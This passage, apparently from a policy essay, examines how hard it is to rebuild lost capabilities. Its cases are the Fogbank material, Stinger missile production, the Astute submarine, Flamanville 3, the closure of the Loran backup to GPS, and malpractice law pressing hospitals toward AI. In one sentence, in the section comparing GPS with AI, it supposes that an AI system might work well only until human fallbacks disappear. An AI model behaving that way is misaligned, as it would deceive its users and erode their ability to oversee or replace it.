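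Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They had left their written records behind, so they helped compile a manual from memory. The British bomb still took five years and differed from the American one. Los Alamos had needed several thousand people, and the veterans knew what the finished product should be like, but often not how other departments had made its parts. An early plan for Britain's whole atomic research establishment allowed for fewer than 400 staff, but by 1952 the establishment had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

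Later programmes had similar trouble. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still needed several years to make it work. Iraq bought much of the equipment it wanted and collected the published research, but had not succeeded by 1991. This was partly because it lacked skilled staff, though an Israeli air raid in 1981 had also set the programme back.

MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the delays are weaker evidence than they look. These countries also had to produce the nuclear material, so nobody can tell how long the design alone would have taken. The first test in each foreign programme also seems to have worked, which would be surprising if success depended heavily on knowledge that only the Americans had. Later countries had the advantage of knowing that the task was possible, though. A hospital returning to human readers would have the same advantage, because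 everyone would know that people had once read mammograms without AI.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers there already relied on computer programs of up to a million lines, but insisted that the programs could not replace human judgement, which they had learned by working with experienced colleagues and seeing how their designs performed in tests. Some may have stressed this because they opposed a ban on testing, but the laboratories' computer specialists, who had more reason to defend the programs, did not contradict them. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* puts the number of fully experienced American designers at no more than a few dozen. The American stockpile stewardship programme has since tried to preserve such expertise without nuclear tests.

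*Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (2023) argues that to make disarmament as irreversible as possible, a state would have to dismantle a whole network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions, and let tacit knowledge erode. An organisation that wants to be able to return to human work needs to maintain its own network and tacit knowledge, and keeping only one part, such as the manuals, is unlikely to be enough.

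### Fogbank

The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, the code name of a secret material used in some of its nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the early 1990s and dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, began refurbishing the W76 warhead and needed Fogbank again. The agency had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress by the Government Accountability Office.

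The NNSA recognised the danger and planned to build a new factory early enough for two years of trial production, practise in the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute for Fogbank in case everything else failed. But the factory opened about a year late, which halved the time for trials. It was the first new manufacturing plant on the site in 30 years, so the people building it were out of practice too. The NNSA moved the pilot plant's funding to other programmes for a time. It also put off the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and felt sure it could do so again. In a review of an earlier refurbishment, the NNSA had itself warned against assuming that "we did it before so we can do it again."

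In March 2007 the NNSA found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort failed to fix them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was finished a year late. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million. The NNSA spent $22 million of this on solving the production problems, $23 million on the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant on standby, which included maintaining the skills of technicians who were waiting for warheads to assemble.

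The new factory's Fogbank was apparently too pure. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* summarises an article from a Los Alamos journal, which explained that staff had reconstructed the process from historical records. The original material had contained an essential impurity, but people discovered that it mattered only when the process changed, and the NNSA had to modify the new process to restore it. If the original workers did not know that the impurity mattered, this was not tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense, because nobody had it, and interviewing them before they retired would not have helped.

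In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the NNSA denied having forgotten the recipe but admitted that the loss of experienced staff had complicated the work. It described the new material as at least as good as the old. The Center blamed mismanagement for the delay and saw no evidence of a lack of expertise. Both explanations fit GAO's account. The NNSA needed two years of trials because it had lost knowledge, but poor management left time for only one year of them.

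### The Stinger missile

The Stinger is a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the American government had not bought one for about 18 years, although its manufacturer, Raytheon, was still making a limited number for a foreign customer (Breaking Defense, 2022). The United States sent Ukraine nearly 2,000 Stingers from its stocks and ordered replacements that May.

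*Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (Defense One, 2023) reports that Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, expected the first missiles to take about 30 months. The company brought back retired employees in their 70s to teach new staff and took old test equipment out of storage. Engineers had to redesign some obsolete electronics. Automating production would have meant redesigning a major part of the missile and certifying the weapon again, so workers still built it largely as their predecessors had four decades earlier.

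GovCon Wire puts the order at $624 million for 1,300 missiles, test equipment and work on outdated components. Most of that spending would have been necessary even without a pause, so the cost of the restart is unknown. Shephard's *US Army orders more Stingers* reported that the army expected Raytheon to finish the work by the end of June 2026.

The small foreign order kept production going but did not keep all the suppliers in business. The foreign customer provided many of the obsolete parts for its own missiles, and few of those parts were left. Some of the delay might have happened even if the Stinger line had never slowed down. GAO found that one missile programme's wait for electronic parts had grown from 19 to 34 months within two years, and that slow deliveries were affecting many weapons programmes.

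Some foreign companies could help because they had made the Stinger missile before. Fiorenza reports in *RTX's Raytheon and Diehl Defence sign MOU on Stinger missile co-production* that the German company Diehl agreed to make parts similar to those its predecessor companies had produced from 1992 to 2002. In July 2026, Raytheon (2026) announced plans to double production, with Diehl making the guidance section and final assembly taking place in the Netherlands.

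### Submarines and reactors

Large projects are harder to restart because builders can't practise on hundreds of small units. Britain began building its last Vanguard-class submarine in 1993 and HMS *Astute*, the first of its next class, in 2001. The Barrow-in-Furness shipyard was finishing older submarines for much of that time, but it had lost many of its designers and people experienced in the early stages of construction. The Ministry of Defence had also handed much of the responsibility for the design to the contractor, which made problems harder to spot.

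In 2003 the ministry agreed to pay about £430 million more, and the contractor, BAE Systems, took on about £250 million of extra cost. BAE also brought in experienced staff from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The navy commissioned *Astute* in 2010, about five years late.

France, which gets most of its electricity from nuclear power, did not start building any reactors between 1991 and 2007. The state-controlled electricity company EDF expected the next one, Flamanville 3 in Normandy, to take about five years and cost €3.3 billion. It took 17 years to connect to the grid and cost about €13 billion, excluding financing. Among other problems, EDF had to redo several important welds. Jean-Martin Folz, who reviewed the project in 2019, blamed a general loss of skills as well as poor management and an unrealistic first estimate.

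Flamanville 3 was also a new type of reactor, which would have been difficult even for an industry with recent experience. China was building many reactors when it began one of the same type at Taishan in 2009. That reactor entered commercial operation in 2018, which was also late, but it took about half as long as the French one. China's experience was probably part of the reason, though the two countries also differ in labour costs, regulation and much else.

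| Case | What had gone | Length of the lapse | Cost of rebuilding | Time to rebuild | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | Factory, most of the experts, important process knowledge | About 10 years | $69 million above plan | About 8 years | Old records, a pilot plant, help from other laboratories and companies |
| Stinger | Most trained workers, some parts suppliers | About 18 years without American orders | Unknown; part of a $624 million order | About 30 months expected before the first missiles | Retired employees, stored equipment, a small foreign order |
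| *Astute* | Designers, early-stage construction skills | About 8 years between construction starts | About £680 million extra agreed in 2003 | 13 years from order to service, about 5 more than planned | American submarine builders, more public money |
| Flamanville 3 | Construction and welding skills, project management | 16 years between construction starts | Rise from €3.3 billion to about €13 billion | 17 years, about 12 more than planned | Continued state backing, repeated repairs |

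### What made recovery slower or faster

How long a skill can lapse before nobody is left to teach it depends on the age of its last practitioners. Raytheon's retirees were in their 70s in 2023, so they had been in their 50s when the American orders stopped. If the pause had lasted 40 years, most of them would have been dead or too old to help. All the lapses in the table are shorter than 40 years, so they cannot test Polanyi's claim about skills that disappear for a generation or more.

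Bringing back retired workers works best when the rest of the production system still exists. Retired workers could show Raytheon's new staff how to assemble a missile, but they could not supply parts that nobody made any more. Money can shorten some of these delays, as wartime mobilisation shows, but an organisation first has to know what is missing, and the NNSA could not have bought knowledge of the impurity from anyone.

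Rules may also have become stricter while the work was suspended. The new Fogbank factory had to meet modern health and safety requirements, and its opening was delayed because the NNSA and its contractor disagreed about how to apply them. A profession returning to unaided work might have to meet quality standards that regulators had set for work done with AI, even if its members were as good as their predecessors.

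Foreign expertise helped most where another country had kept doing similar work. Electric Boat had continued to design and build submarines, so it could lend Britain people with current experience. If every country delegates the same task to AI at about the same time, none will have people with current experience to lend.

### The cases that nobody writes about

GAO studied Fogbank because Congress had asked about the management of the refurbishment programme, and journalists wrote about the Stinger because a war had made the missile urgently needed. There is little reason to investigate a company that restarts a production line easily, and hardly anyone studies a skill that society gave up and never missed.

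Suppose governments abandon 100 capabilities. They never need 70 of them again, restart 20 easily and struggle to restart the other 10. If people write about only those 10, readers will think that every restart is painful, even though two thirds of the attempts went well and abandoning 90 of the 100 capabilities did no serious harm.

The bias can also make recovery look easier than it is. If rebuilding seems hopeless, nobody tries, and there is no project to write about. The four projects in the table were also backed by governments willing to pay for years of delay. A private hospital or an accounting firm would probably have given up much earlier.

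Researchers could get a fairer picture by listing every production line that a defence ministry closed in a particular year and finding out what happened to each. They would need a similar list of tasks that companies had automated. Such studies are hard to find, perhaps because they would be less interesting to do than an investigation of Fogbank.

### From production lines to professional judgement

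Many cognitive skills should be cheaper to rebuild than a production line. A hospital returning to human readers for mammograms would not need a special factory or have to replace obsolete missile parts. Its trainees could practise on thousands of stored images with known outcomes and check each answer within seconds, whereas the Fogbank engineers had to make a batch and test it.

But a lost cognitive skill is easier to overlook. When a factory closes, everyone knows nobody is making the product, whereas a screening programme would keep running after the last reader who was competent without AI had left. A hospital may also have less time to recover the skill. The navy could keep its old warheads in service while the NNSA relearned how to make Fogbank, but a hospital that suddenly withdrew its AI would have women waiting for their results.

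Errors of judgement can also take longer to discover than a bad batch of material, and a missed cancer may go unnoticed for years. If a hospital relied on the AI's own readings to decide which answers were correct, trainees would learn its mistakes as well.

The work may also have changed in the meantime. Raytheon was making nearly the same missile as before, so its retirees' knowledge was still useful. After 20 years of delegation, a hospital would probably have new scanners and different guidelines, so a retired radiologist could teach only part of the job.

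MSDN (2016), a Microsoft magazine for programmers, compared Fogbank with the effort to fix old programs before the year 2000, when retired programmers returned to work on billions of lines of mostly forgotten code. The code had survived, but knowledge of a program's context begins to fade as soon as its team breaks up. The magazine recommended leaving instructions for anyone who might have to revive a project, but warned that even expensive documentation would leave things out.

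The nuclear weapons designers are perhaps the closest parallel to professionals who work with AI, because they too exercised judgement alongside powerful software. They relied on tests to check their judgement, much as radiologists rely on learning which patients turned out to have cancer. A hospital could preserve some of this feedback by keeping past images with confirmed outcomes, including cancers that the AI missed. It would be wise to do this while it still has people who can read the images unaided and explain why some are difficult.

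## Satellite navigation and timing as a reliance that was never reversed

The United States relearned how to make Fogbank because its warheads needed it. Governments have rarely felt similar pressure over satellite navigation because it almost always works. American officials have known since at least 2001 that much of the economy depends on weak radio signals from space, yet at the end of 2026 the country still has no national ground-based backup.

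### How satellites supply position and time

The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS), which the American military runs, carry atomic clocks and constantly broadcast the time and their own positions. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond, a millionth of a second, so a receiver can work out its distance from a satellite:

distance = speed of light × (time of arrival − receiver's clock error − time of sending)

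A phone has only a cheap clock, so it must calculate the clock's error along with its own latitude, longitude and height. Signals from four satellites give it four equations, which are enough to find all four unknowns.

The receiver therefore calculates the exact time as well as its location. Without satellites, a company that needed time accurate to a microsecond would have to buy an atomic clock or a special link to one. Many modern phone networks need such accuracy because neighbouring masts switch between sending and receiving on the same frequency, and their clocks must stay within about 1.5 microseconds of a common reference. Power companies locate a fault by timing when the electrical surge reaches each end of the line, and an error of one microsecond moves the estimate by about 150 metres. European rules require the fastest financial traders to keep their clocks within 100 microseconds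 of official time so that regulators can reconstruct the order of trades.

### A dependence that nobody chose

GPS's first chief architect, Brad Parkinson, told Congress in 1975 that civilians would be able to use the system too. Early receivers were racks of electronics with seats for two operators, and they eventually shrank to a chip costing a few dollars, as Dana Goward recounts in a column reproduced in RNTF's *GPS Backup at Home* (2026). (RNTF is the Resilient Navigation and Timing Foundation, an American group that campaigns for backups to GPS.)

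Governments encouraged civilian use, and in 2000 the United States stopped deliberately making the civilian signal less accurate. But each company adopted GPS because it was cheap and worked well, and nobody decided that phone networks or power grids should depend on it. According to a 2019 study by RTI International, an American research institute, GPS had produced $1.4 trillion in benefits for ten American industries, about 90% of it after 2010.

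### Warnings, a closure and an unfunded law

Before GPS, many ships and aircraft used Loran, a system of powerful radio transmitters on the ground. Navigators found their position from small differences in the signals' arrival times. At the height of the Cold War, Loran covered 70% of the northern hemisphere, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). Loran signals are much stronger than those from satellites, so they are harder to block.

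In 1998 a presidential directive required the Department of Transportation to study how vulnerable American transport was to a loss of GPS. Aviation Today (2001) reported that security concerns delayed the report's publication until 10 September 2001. The department warned in it that both accidents and attacks could disrupt GPS. In March 2002 the department accepted all of the report's recommendations, according to Government Executive's *Transportation pledges to secure Global Positioning System* (2002). Its plan included deciding whether the country needed to keep Loran-C, the version of Loran then in use.

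An expert panel led by Parkinson later recommended upgrading Loran-C to a more accurate version, eLoran, as a national backup, and in 2008 the Department of Homeland Security said it would do so. But in May 2009 President Obama declared Loran-C obsolete. In October Congress allowed its closure, and the Coast Guard began switching off the transmitters in February 2010, according to the government's archived page *LORAN-C Infrastructure & E-LORAN*. The White House expected the closure to save $190 million over five years.

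Congress changed its mind in 2018 and passed a law telling the Secretary of Transportation to set up a backup for GPS timing. RNTF's *National Timing Security and Resilience Act sent to President* (2018) explains that the law set a target date of 2020 but provided no money for the system, and that Congress had funded only a $10 million demonstration. The law's text, as reproduced by PolicyRisk, made the duty "subject to the availability of appropriations". The department tested technologies from 11 companies, concluded in 2021 that no single one would meet every need, and did not build a national system.

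### What an outage would cost

RTI International's 2019 study estimated that losing GPS would cost the American economy about $1 billion a day. It assumed a 30-day outage, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *DOC Study on Economic Benefits of GPS*. The loss would be 50% higher in April and May, when farmers use GPS for planting, ExecutiveGov (2019) reported. According to RTI's *Analyzing the Importance of the Global Positioning System Throughout the U.S. Economy*, the damage would also depend on whether other countries' satellites failed and how quickly industries could go back to older technology. Nobody has seen an outage like this, so the study relied on experts' estimates of how well industries would cope.

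Britain's 2026 Space Strategy, quoted in RNTF's *New UK Space Strategy has lots on Resilient PNT* (2026), estimates that losing satellite navigation would cost £1.4 billion for one day and £7.64 billion for a week. The British economy is much smaller than the American one, so this estimate and RTI's American one can't both be accurate for the same kind of loss. They differ partly because RTI counted only ten private industries.

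A rough calculation suggests that closing Loran-C was a poor saving. Keeping it would have cost about $38 million a year. A backup at that price that halved the $30 billion loss from a 30-day outage would pay for itself if such outages happened more than once in about 400 years. Outages would actually have to be more frequent than that to justify the backup, because an upgrade to eLoran would have cost more and Loran could not guide a tractor to within a few centimetres. RTI thinks a prolonged outage may be unlikely, but an insurer would not usually ignore a 1-in-400 annual risk of such a large loss.

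In January 2016, while the US Air Force was retiring an old GPS satellite, a software error led about 15 others to broadcast a time correction that was wrong by 13 microseconds. The fault lasted for roughly half a day. Navigation still worked, because receivers use this correction only to convert GPS time to official time. Phone companies in several countries received floods of alarms, and parts of the BBC's digital radio network were interrupted, but there was no general breakdown. Many networks had local clocks that could keep good time for some hours without GPS. The accident showed that those clocks are useful in a short failure, but it is little guide to a 30-day outage, when most of them would drift too far.

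### Pilots and ships with false or missing signals

Deliberate interference is much more common than satellite failure. Jamming drowns out the satellites' signals with noise, while spoofing imitates them so that a receiver calculates a false position or time.

In spring 2024, jamming in the Baltic region forced two Finnair flights to turn back from Tartu in Estonia, where the approach procedures relied on GPS. The airline suspended the route for about a month, until the airport introduced an approach using ground-based radio beacons. Most other airports already had such an approach. Tartu recovered quickly because airliners still carried the equipment to use beacons and crews still had a procedure to follow.

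From September 2023, crews flying near Baghdad told OPSGROUP, a network that collects such reports, that spoofing was giving their aircraft false positions. Some aircraft also lost their backup, the inertial system, which estimates position from the aircraft's own movements. These systems were taking corrections from GPS, so they absorbed the false data. One crew had to ask air traffic control for the time and their location. Controllers could usually guide aircraft by radar, but one business jet nearly entered Iranian airspace without permission. Some crews also got false warnings that they were about to hit the ground. A pilot who has heard several of these may react slowly to a real one.

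Ships have more time to react, but jamming and false positions still disrupt them. In 2016 hundreds of South Korean fishing boats returned to port after GPS jamming, which also made their nets hard to find, gCaptain reported. Other ships that lost GPS around that time managed with compasses and other aids. In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and maritime analysts blamed false satellite positions. Sailors can check a position against radar or landmarks, but they first have to suspect that it is wrong.

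Aviation has kept more of its older equipment than shipping has. The US Federal Aviation Administration is closing about a third of its VOR beacons, which tell pilots their direction from a known point. It is keeping the rest so that an aircraft that loses GPS over the mainland should be within 100 nautical miles of an airport where it can land without GPS. This compromise is cheap because the beacons, receivers and procedures already exist. Pilots may still struggle to use them, as nearly all of those Casner and colleagues tested did, and a pilot who hasn't used them for years may need help from a controller.

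### Backups at the end of 2026

American plans are still vague. In October 2026 a senior defence official spoke of "ground-based GPS" for military bases, but Goward found no further details and could not tell whether it would be open to civilians. The US Space Force has also bought navigation and timing services from the satellite company OneWeb, according to RNTF's *Space Force OneWeb Contract Adds GPS Backup* (2026). OneWeb's satellites would help if GPS alone failed, but a severe solar storm could affect both systems.

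Britain kept one Loran transmitter as a source of time when its European partners closed theirs after 2015, and now plans a network of six, according to Inside GNSS's *Republic of Korea (ROK) Leading Global Collaboration on eLoran*. In November 2025 the UK government committed £71 million to start work on the network, as announced in *Landmark government investment to safeguard the essential signals we all rely on*. The government estimates that an outage would cost the country about that much in the first 75 minutes. The network does not exist yet, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (2025) expected the contract to build and run it to last from April 2027 to the end of 2030. The government is also spending £248 million on a National Timing Centre, which will distribute time from atomic clocks on the ground.

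South Korea has gone further. American forces installed its Loran-C system in 1979, and South Korea took it over ten years later and never closed it. After North Korea began jamming GPS in 2010, the government decided to upgrade to eLoran, but contract cancellations delayed the work. A test system began operating only in June 2021, according to *First Demonstration of the Korean eLoran Accuracy in a Narrow Waterway* (2021). The country now has three main transmitters, two of them from the old system, and on 1 December 2026 it announced plans for three more (Kim, 2026, *South Korea to install 3 navigation stations*).

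A backup needs more than transmitters. A ship needs signals from three of them and a receiver, which gCaptain said would cost thousands of dollars to install. Hills and soil also slow the signals, so engineers have to map the delay around each port. *Correlation Analysis between Terrain Features and eLoran Spatial ASF* (Yu and Son, 2026) used a map of two South Korean ports with 18,995 points. A country that closed its Loran system and wanted it back would have to redo this kind of work as well as put up the masts.

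China, Russia and Saudi Arabia also kept their Loran systems, according to Inside GNSS. China now combines its own satellites with Loran and other ground-based sources, which Goward thinks puts the United States at a serious disadvantage. He campaigns for eLoran and so has reason to stress the gap, but nobody disputes that China has a working ground system and the United States does not.

### Star sights and spatial memory

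Navigators can also fall back on their own skills. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation, which finds a ship's position from the height of the sun and stars, in 2006. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because of worries about attacks on GPS. The skill was easy to recover because the method was fully written down, many older officers had used it, and international rules still required merchant officers to learn it. But the new course took only a few hours, which is enough to understand the method but probably not enough to use it well on a rolling deck. Celestial navigation also needs a clear sky, and a good star sight is accurate only to a mile or so. That is accurate enough for safe navigation in mid-ocean, but not for guiding a ship into a harbour, and the method can't replace the GPS time signals that phone networks use.

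Ordinary drivers may be losing a more basic skill. In *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in virtual environments they had to navigate unaided. Those who had used GPS more over their lives had worse spatial memory. GPS could weaken spatial memory, or people who get lost easily could use GPS more. Dahmani and Bohbot favour the first explanation because heavy users did not say they had turned to GPS out of a poor sense of direction. This is only moderate support, since people can misjudge their own abilities, as airline pilots have done.

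Three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the drivers. Those who had used GPS more in the meantime showed a steeper decline. Following the same people is a better design, but with only 13 of them, even a measured correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from 0.07 to 0.87. The drivers also chose how much to use GPS, so something else, such as a change in how often they went to new places, could explain both the use and the decline. The study justifies a larger one in which researchers ask some drivers to switch off their GPS, which would also show whether the memory comes back.

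### Why the warnings were not enough

No bank or phone company would gain enough from a national backup to pay for it alone, and competitors could use it too once it existed. Governments normally pay for such things, but it was unclear which part of the US government should. In 2018 congressional leaders took the timing provision out of a defence bill, partly to make clear that civilian departments were responsible, according to RNTF's *GPS Backup Provision Moved Out of Defense Bill, Into Civil Dept Legislation* (2018). The Department of Transportation was then in charge of a system that would mostly benefit telecommunications, finance and electricity. Goward now wants the Department of Defense to take over.

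Receivers are a further obstacle, because manufacturers have little reason to make them before there is a signal, and a signal is of little use without them. This is the same problem of increasing returns that protects an established technology, and closing Loran-C made it worse by removing the existing users. In January 2026 the British government bought prototype timing receivers from the only supplier with a suitable product, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *eLoran Timing Receivers* (2026).

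The main reason is probably that GPS rarely fails. A minister who cuts a backup saves money this year and will most likely leave office before any loss occurs. South Korea supports this explanation, since it faced repeated jamming and did build a backup, although the first working system took over ten years. Yu and Son cite 578 reported incidents in 2024, up from 39 in 2023, and more than 500 aircraft affected in five days in 2025. According to *North Korean GPS jamming along border has plummeted this year, data shows* (Kim, 2026), the jamming has since fallen sharply, although faults in the monitoring equipment have increased. It is unclear whether the three new stations will get their funding if the quiet lasts.

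There is also a reasonable case for having done less, since many receivers can now use European, Russian and Chinese satellites as well as GPS, and companies that need exact time can buy better clocks. These measures protect well against a fault in GPS alone but less well against jamming, because all four systems use weak signals on similar frequencies and clocks stay accurate enough for only a limited time without a signal. American governments could defend choosing something other than Loran, but it is harder to defend accepting the warnings of 2001 and then closing the existing backup without replacing it.

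### How far the comparison with AI goes

AI could become indispensable the way satellite navigation did, through thousands of separate purchases that each make sense. The fallback could also disappear, because cutting its upkeep is an easy way to save money while the new system works. The corrupted inertial systems are a real example of the correlated errors that could defeat a plan to check one AI with another.

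In some respects, AI would be harder to give up than satellite navigation. A navigator can check a satellite position against a beacon or a coastline, but only another expert can check many of the judgements that people delegate to AI. Engineers can build a radio transmitter from existing designs in a few years, whereas rebuilding a profession that has stopped training people takes teachers as well as time. An AI system, unlike GPS, might also have goals that lead it to work well only until the alternatives are gone.

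In other respects, the problem need not be as bad for AI as it is for GPS. No one ever synchronised a phone network by hand, so the only possible fallback is another machine, which would replace GPS without returning the work to people. Until recently, people did most of the work they now delegate to AI, and many still can. Customers can also choose between competing AI companies, whereas a jammer or solar storm can disrupt every satellite system at once. An AI that made frequent, obvious mistakes would give its users a reason to keep a fallback, as jamming did in South Korea. They would be most likely to abandon the fallback if the AI almost never failed.

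## Laws and court standards that can make AI use a duty

Lawsuits may limit hospitals' choice about using AI, because a patient can sue a doctor who failed to use a tool that would have caught the disease. If courts side with such patients, a hospital that goes back to diagnosing without AI risks paying damages for mistakes the AI would have prevented.

### Negligence and the tugs without working radios

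Negligence means injuring someone else by failing to take reasonable care. The standard of care for doctors is roughly what a reasonably competent doctor in the same specialty would do. A bad outcome doesn't prove negligence, since competent doctors also miss things.

Courts have sometimes demanded more than an industry's usual practice. In March 1928 the tugs *Montrose* and *T.J. Hooper* were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed a safe anchorage in fair weather, met a gale off New Jersey, and each lost a barge. Four other tows had taken shelter, helped by a radio forecast. The two tugs had only their captains' own radios, which didn't work. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left crews to provide their own.

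Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable anyway. He wrote in the 1932 opinion, reproduced in Go Syfert's *The Tj Hooper, 60 F.2d 737 (2d Cir. 1932)*, that a reliable radio set was cheap and that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. In a later case he turned the idea into a formula, under which omitting a precaution is negligent if it would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

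American courts were slower to treat doctors this way, and for a long time a doctor who did what other doctors did was usually not found negligent. By 2009 almost half of the states had moved to a standard of reasonable care, according to *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau, 2019). English law still gives more weight to the profession's judgment. A doctor there is not normally negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have done the same, unless the practice is illogical.

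### From a better tool to the loss of the experts

Froomkin and Kerr are legal scholars and Pineau is a computer scientist. They argue that malpractice law could eventually remove doctors from some kinds of diagnosis, in these steps:

1. An AI becomes measurably better than doctors at a task such as reading scans.
2. Patients with missed diagnoses sue hospitals that didn't use it, so insurers and hospitals make its use compulsory.
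3. Doctors check the AI's work at first, but hospitals save money only by employing fewer of them, so each doctor has more cases to check and less time for each.
4. The AI alone becomes as good as the AI with a doctor. The law then stops requiring the doctor, and relying on doctors alone becomes legally risky.
5. Students avoid the specialty and the experts disappear. When a new type of scanner arrives, nobody can label the images needed to train an AI to read it.

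The second step has precedents. In 1910 a court in Washington State declined to treat failure to take an x-ray as proof of negligence, because witnesses had described x-rays as a matter of extreme care. By 1928 a court in Oregon had accepted that such a failure could be enough for a negligence case. Automated defibrillators became standard for American first responders in 1988, about a decade after the first articles on their clinical use. Froomkin and colleagues expect AI to spread faster than most medical equipment, because a hospital can send its images to a computer elsewhere instead of buying a machine.

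Evidence from breast screening could now start this process. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI found 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the usual two radiologists without it. The rate of false alarms was the same, according to a summary by France's Institut National du Cancer, which also quotes the researchers' view that clinics may consider adopting the method. If a clinic that didn't use AI missed a woman's cancer, she could now cite a large randomised trial in court.

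She might still lose. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers that appeared between screenings fell only from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000 women. That difference could be due to chance. If it is real, using AI means one fewer such cancer for about every 4,800 women. If a late diagnosis does $200,000 of harm, Hand's formula would then make it negligent not to use AI that cost less than about $42 per woman. AI also saves radiologists' time, so its net cost could be below zero, in which case even a small benefit would be enough.

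The trial does not support the fourth step, though, because a radiologist still read every scan. The AI decided whether one or two radiologists should read each one, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*. The trial is evidence for a duty to give radiologists AI, but a court could also use it against a clinic that had stopped using radiologists.

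Current law has not gone far beyond the first step either. *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes an emerging argument that doctors could be negligent for not using accurate AI, but most legal experts still hold the doctor responsible for the final decision. Students haven't abandoned radiology as quickly as some predicted. In 2017–2018, the share of American applicants choosing diagnostic radiology was the highest since 2010, even though the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton had said that medical schools should stop training radiologists.

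A commentary published by Equitable Growth, an American research organisation, objects to the last step. It argues that hospitals need human doctors to establish afterwards whether a diagnosis was right. Biopsies and later illness reveal many errors without anyone rereading the scan, but this evidence can take years to arrive. By then, the pathologists who examine the biopsies may depend on AI too. Froomkin and colleagues also consider letting the old AI label images for the new one. Patients would then need both the old and the new scan, which for x-rays means extra radiation.

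Even if no law or court ruling requires AI, the legal protection for working without it could weaken as AI spreads. An English hospital that stopped using AI could defend itself by pointing to respected radiologists who still worked without it. As more hospitals delegate to AI, fewer such radiologists remain, so the legal risk of going back rises even if the AI gets no better.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

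Few real malpractice cases involve medical AI, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge invented ones. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) describes an experiment in which about 2,000 American adults read a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision, so a higher rating means less risk of liability.

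Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and added Germany, where courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint themselves (*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, 2026).

| AI's advice and doctor's decision | US public, 2020 | US public, 2023 | German public, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
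| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

(The paper prints 60.07 for the German doctors' rating of accepting the unusual dose, but its other statistics imply 6.07.)

All four groups were harshest on doctors who rejected standard advice. In 2019 the legal scholars Price, Gerke and Cohen argued that liability would push doctors to use AI only to confirm what they already planned to do, as summarised in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. The experiments only partly support this, because doctors who followed unusual advice were judged about as harshly as those who rejected it, or slightly less so.

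Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the American result. They found the same pattern, but the penalty for rejecting standard advice fell from 1.90 points to 0.71. People may have become more aware of AI's mistakes, or the two samples may have differed. Either way, the size of the penalty among jurors remains uncertain.

For a hospital thinking of giving up AI, the most important comparison is with a doctor who had none, which neither experiment included. Michael Bernstein and colleagues included one in a study described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). They asked more than 1,300 people to judge radiologists who had missed an abnormality. When the abnormality was a brain bleed and the story did not mention AI, 56% sided with the patient. That share fell to 50% if an AI had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly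 75% if the AI had found it.

By this measure, a radiologist without AI is legally safer than one who overrules it and turns out to be wrong. But the participants who read about a radiologist without AI did not hear that other hospitals used it, or that the radiologist's own hospital had stopped using it. A patient's lawyer would certainly tell a real jury these facts. Adding them to the experiment would be a cheap way to estimate the legal risk of giving up AI.

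Two remedies look promising. The first is to tell people how often the AI wrongly clears a scan. In Bernstein's study, this reduced support for the patient from a half to a third when both the AI and the radiologist had missed the bleed. The second is to have radiologists read the scan before seeing the AI's answer. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a second experiment, with 282 people, in which nearly 75% found against a radiologist who had looked only once, after the AI flagged the scan. That fell to 53% if the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Bernstein told AJMC (2026), a journal on managed care, that the extra reading takes more time. It would also keep radiologists practiced at reading scans without AI, so a hospital could justify the extra time to its trainers as well as its insurer.

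### Governments that required automation

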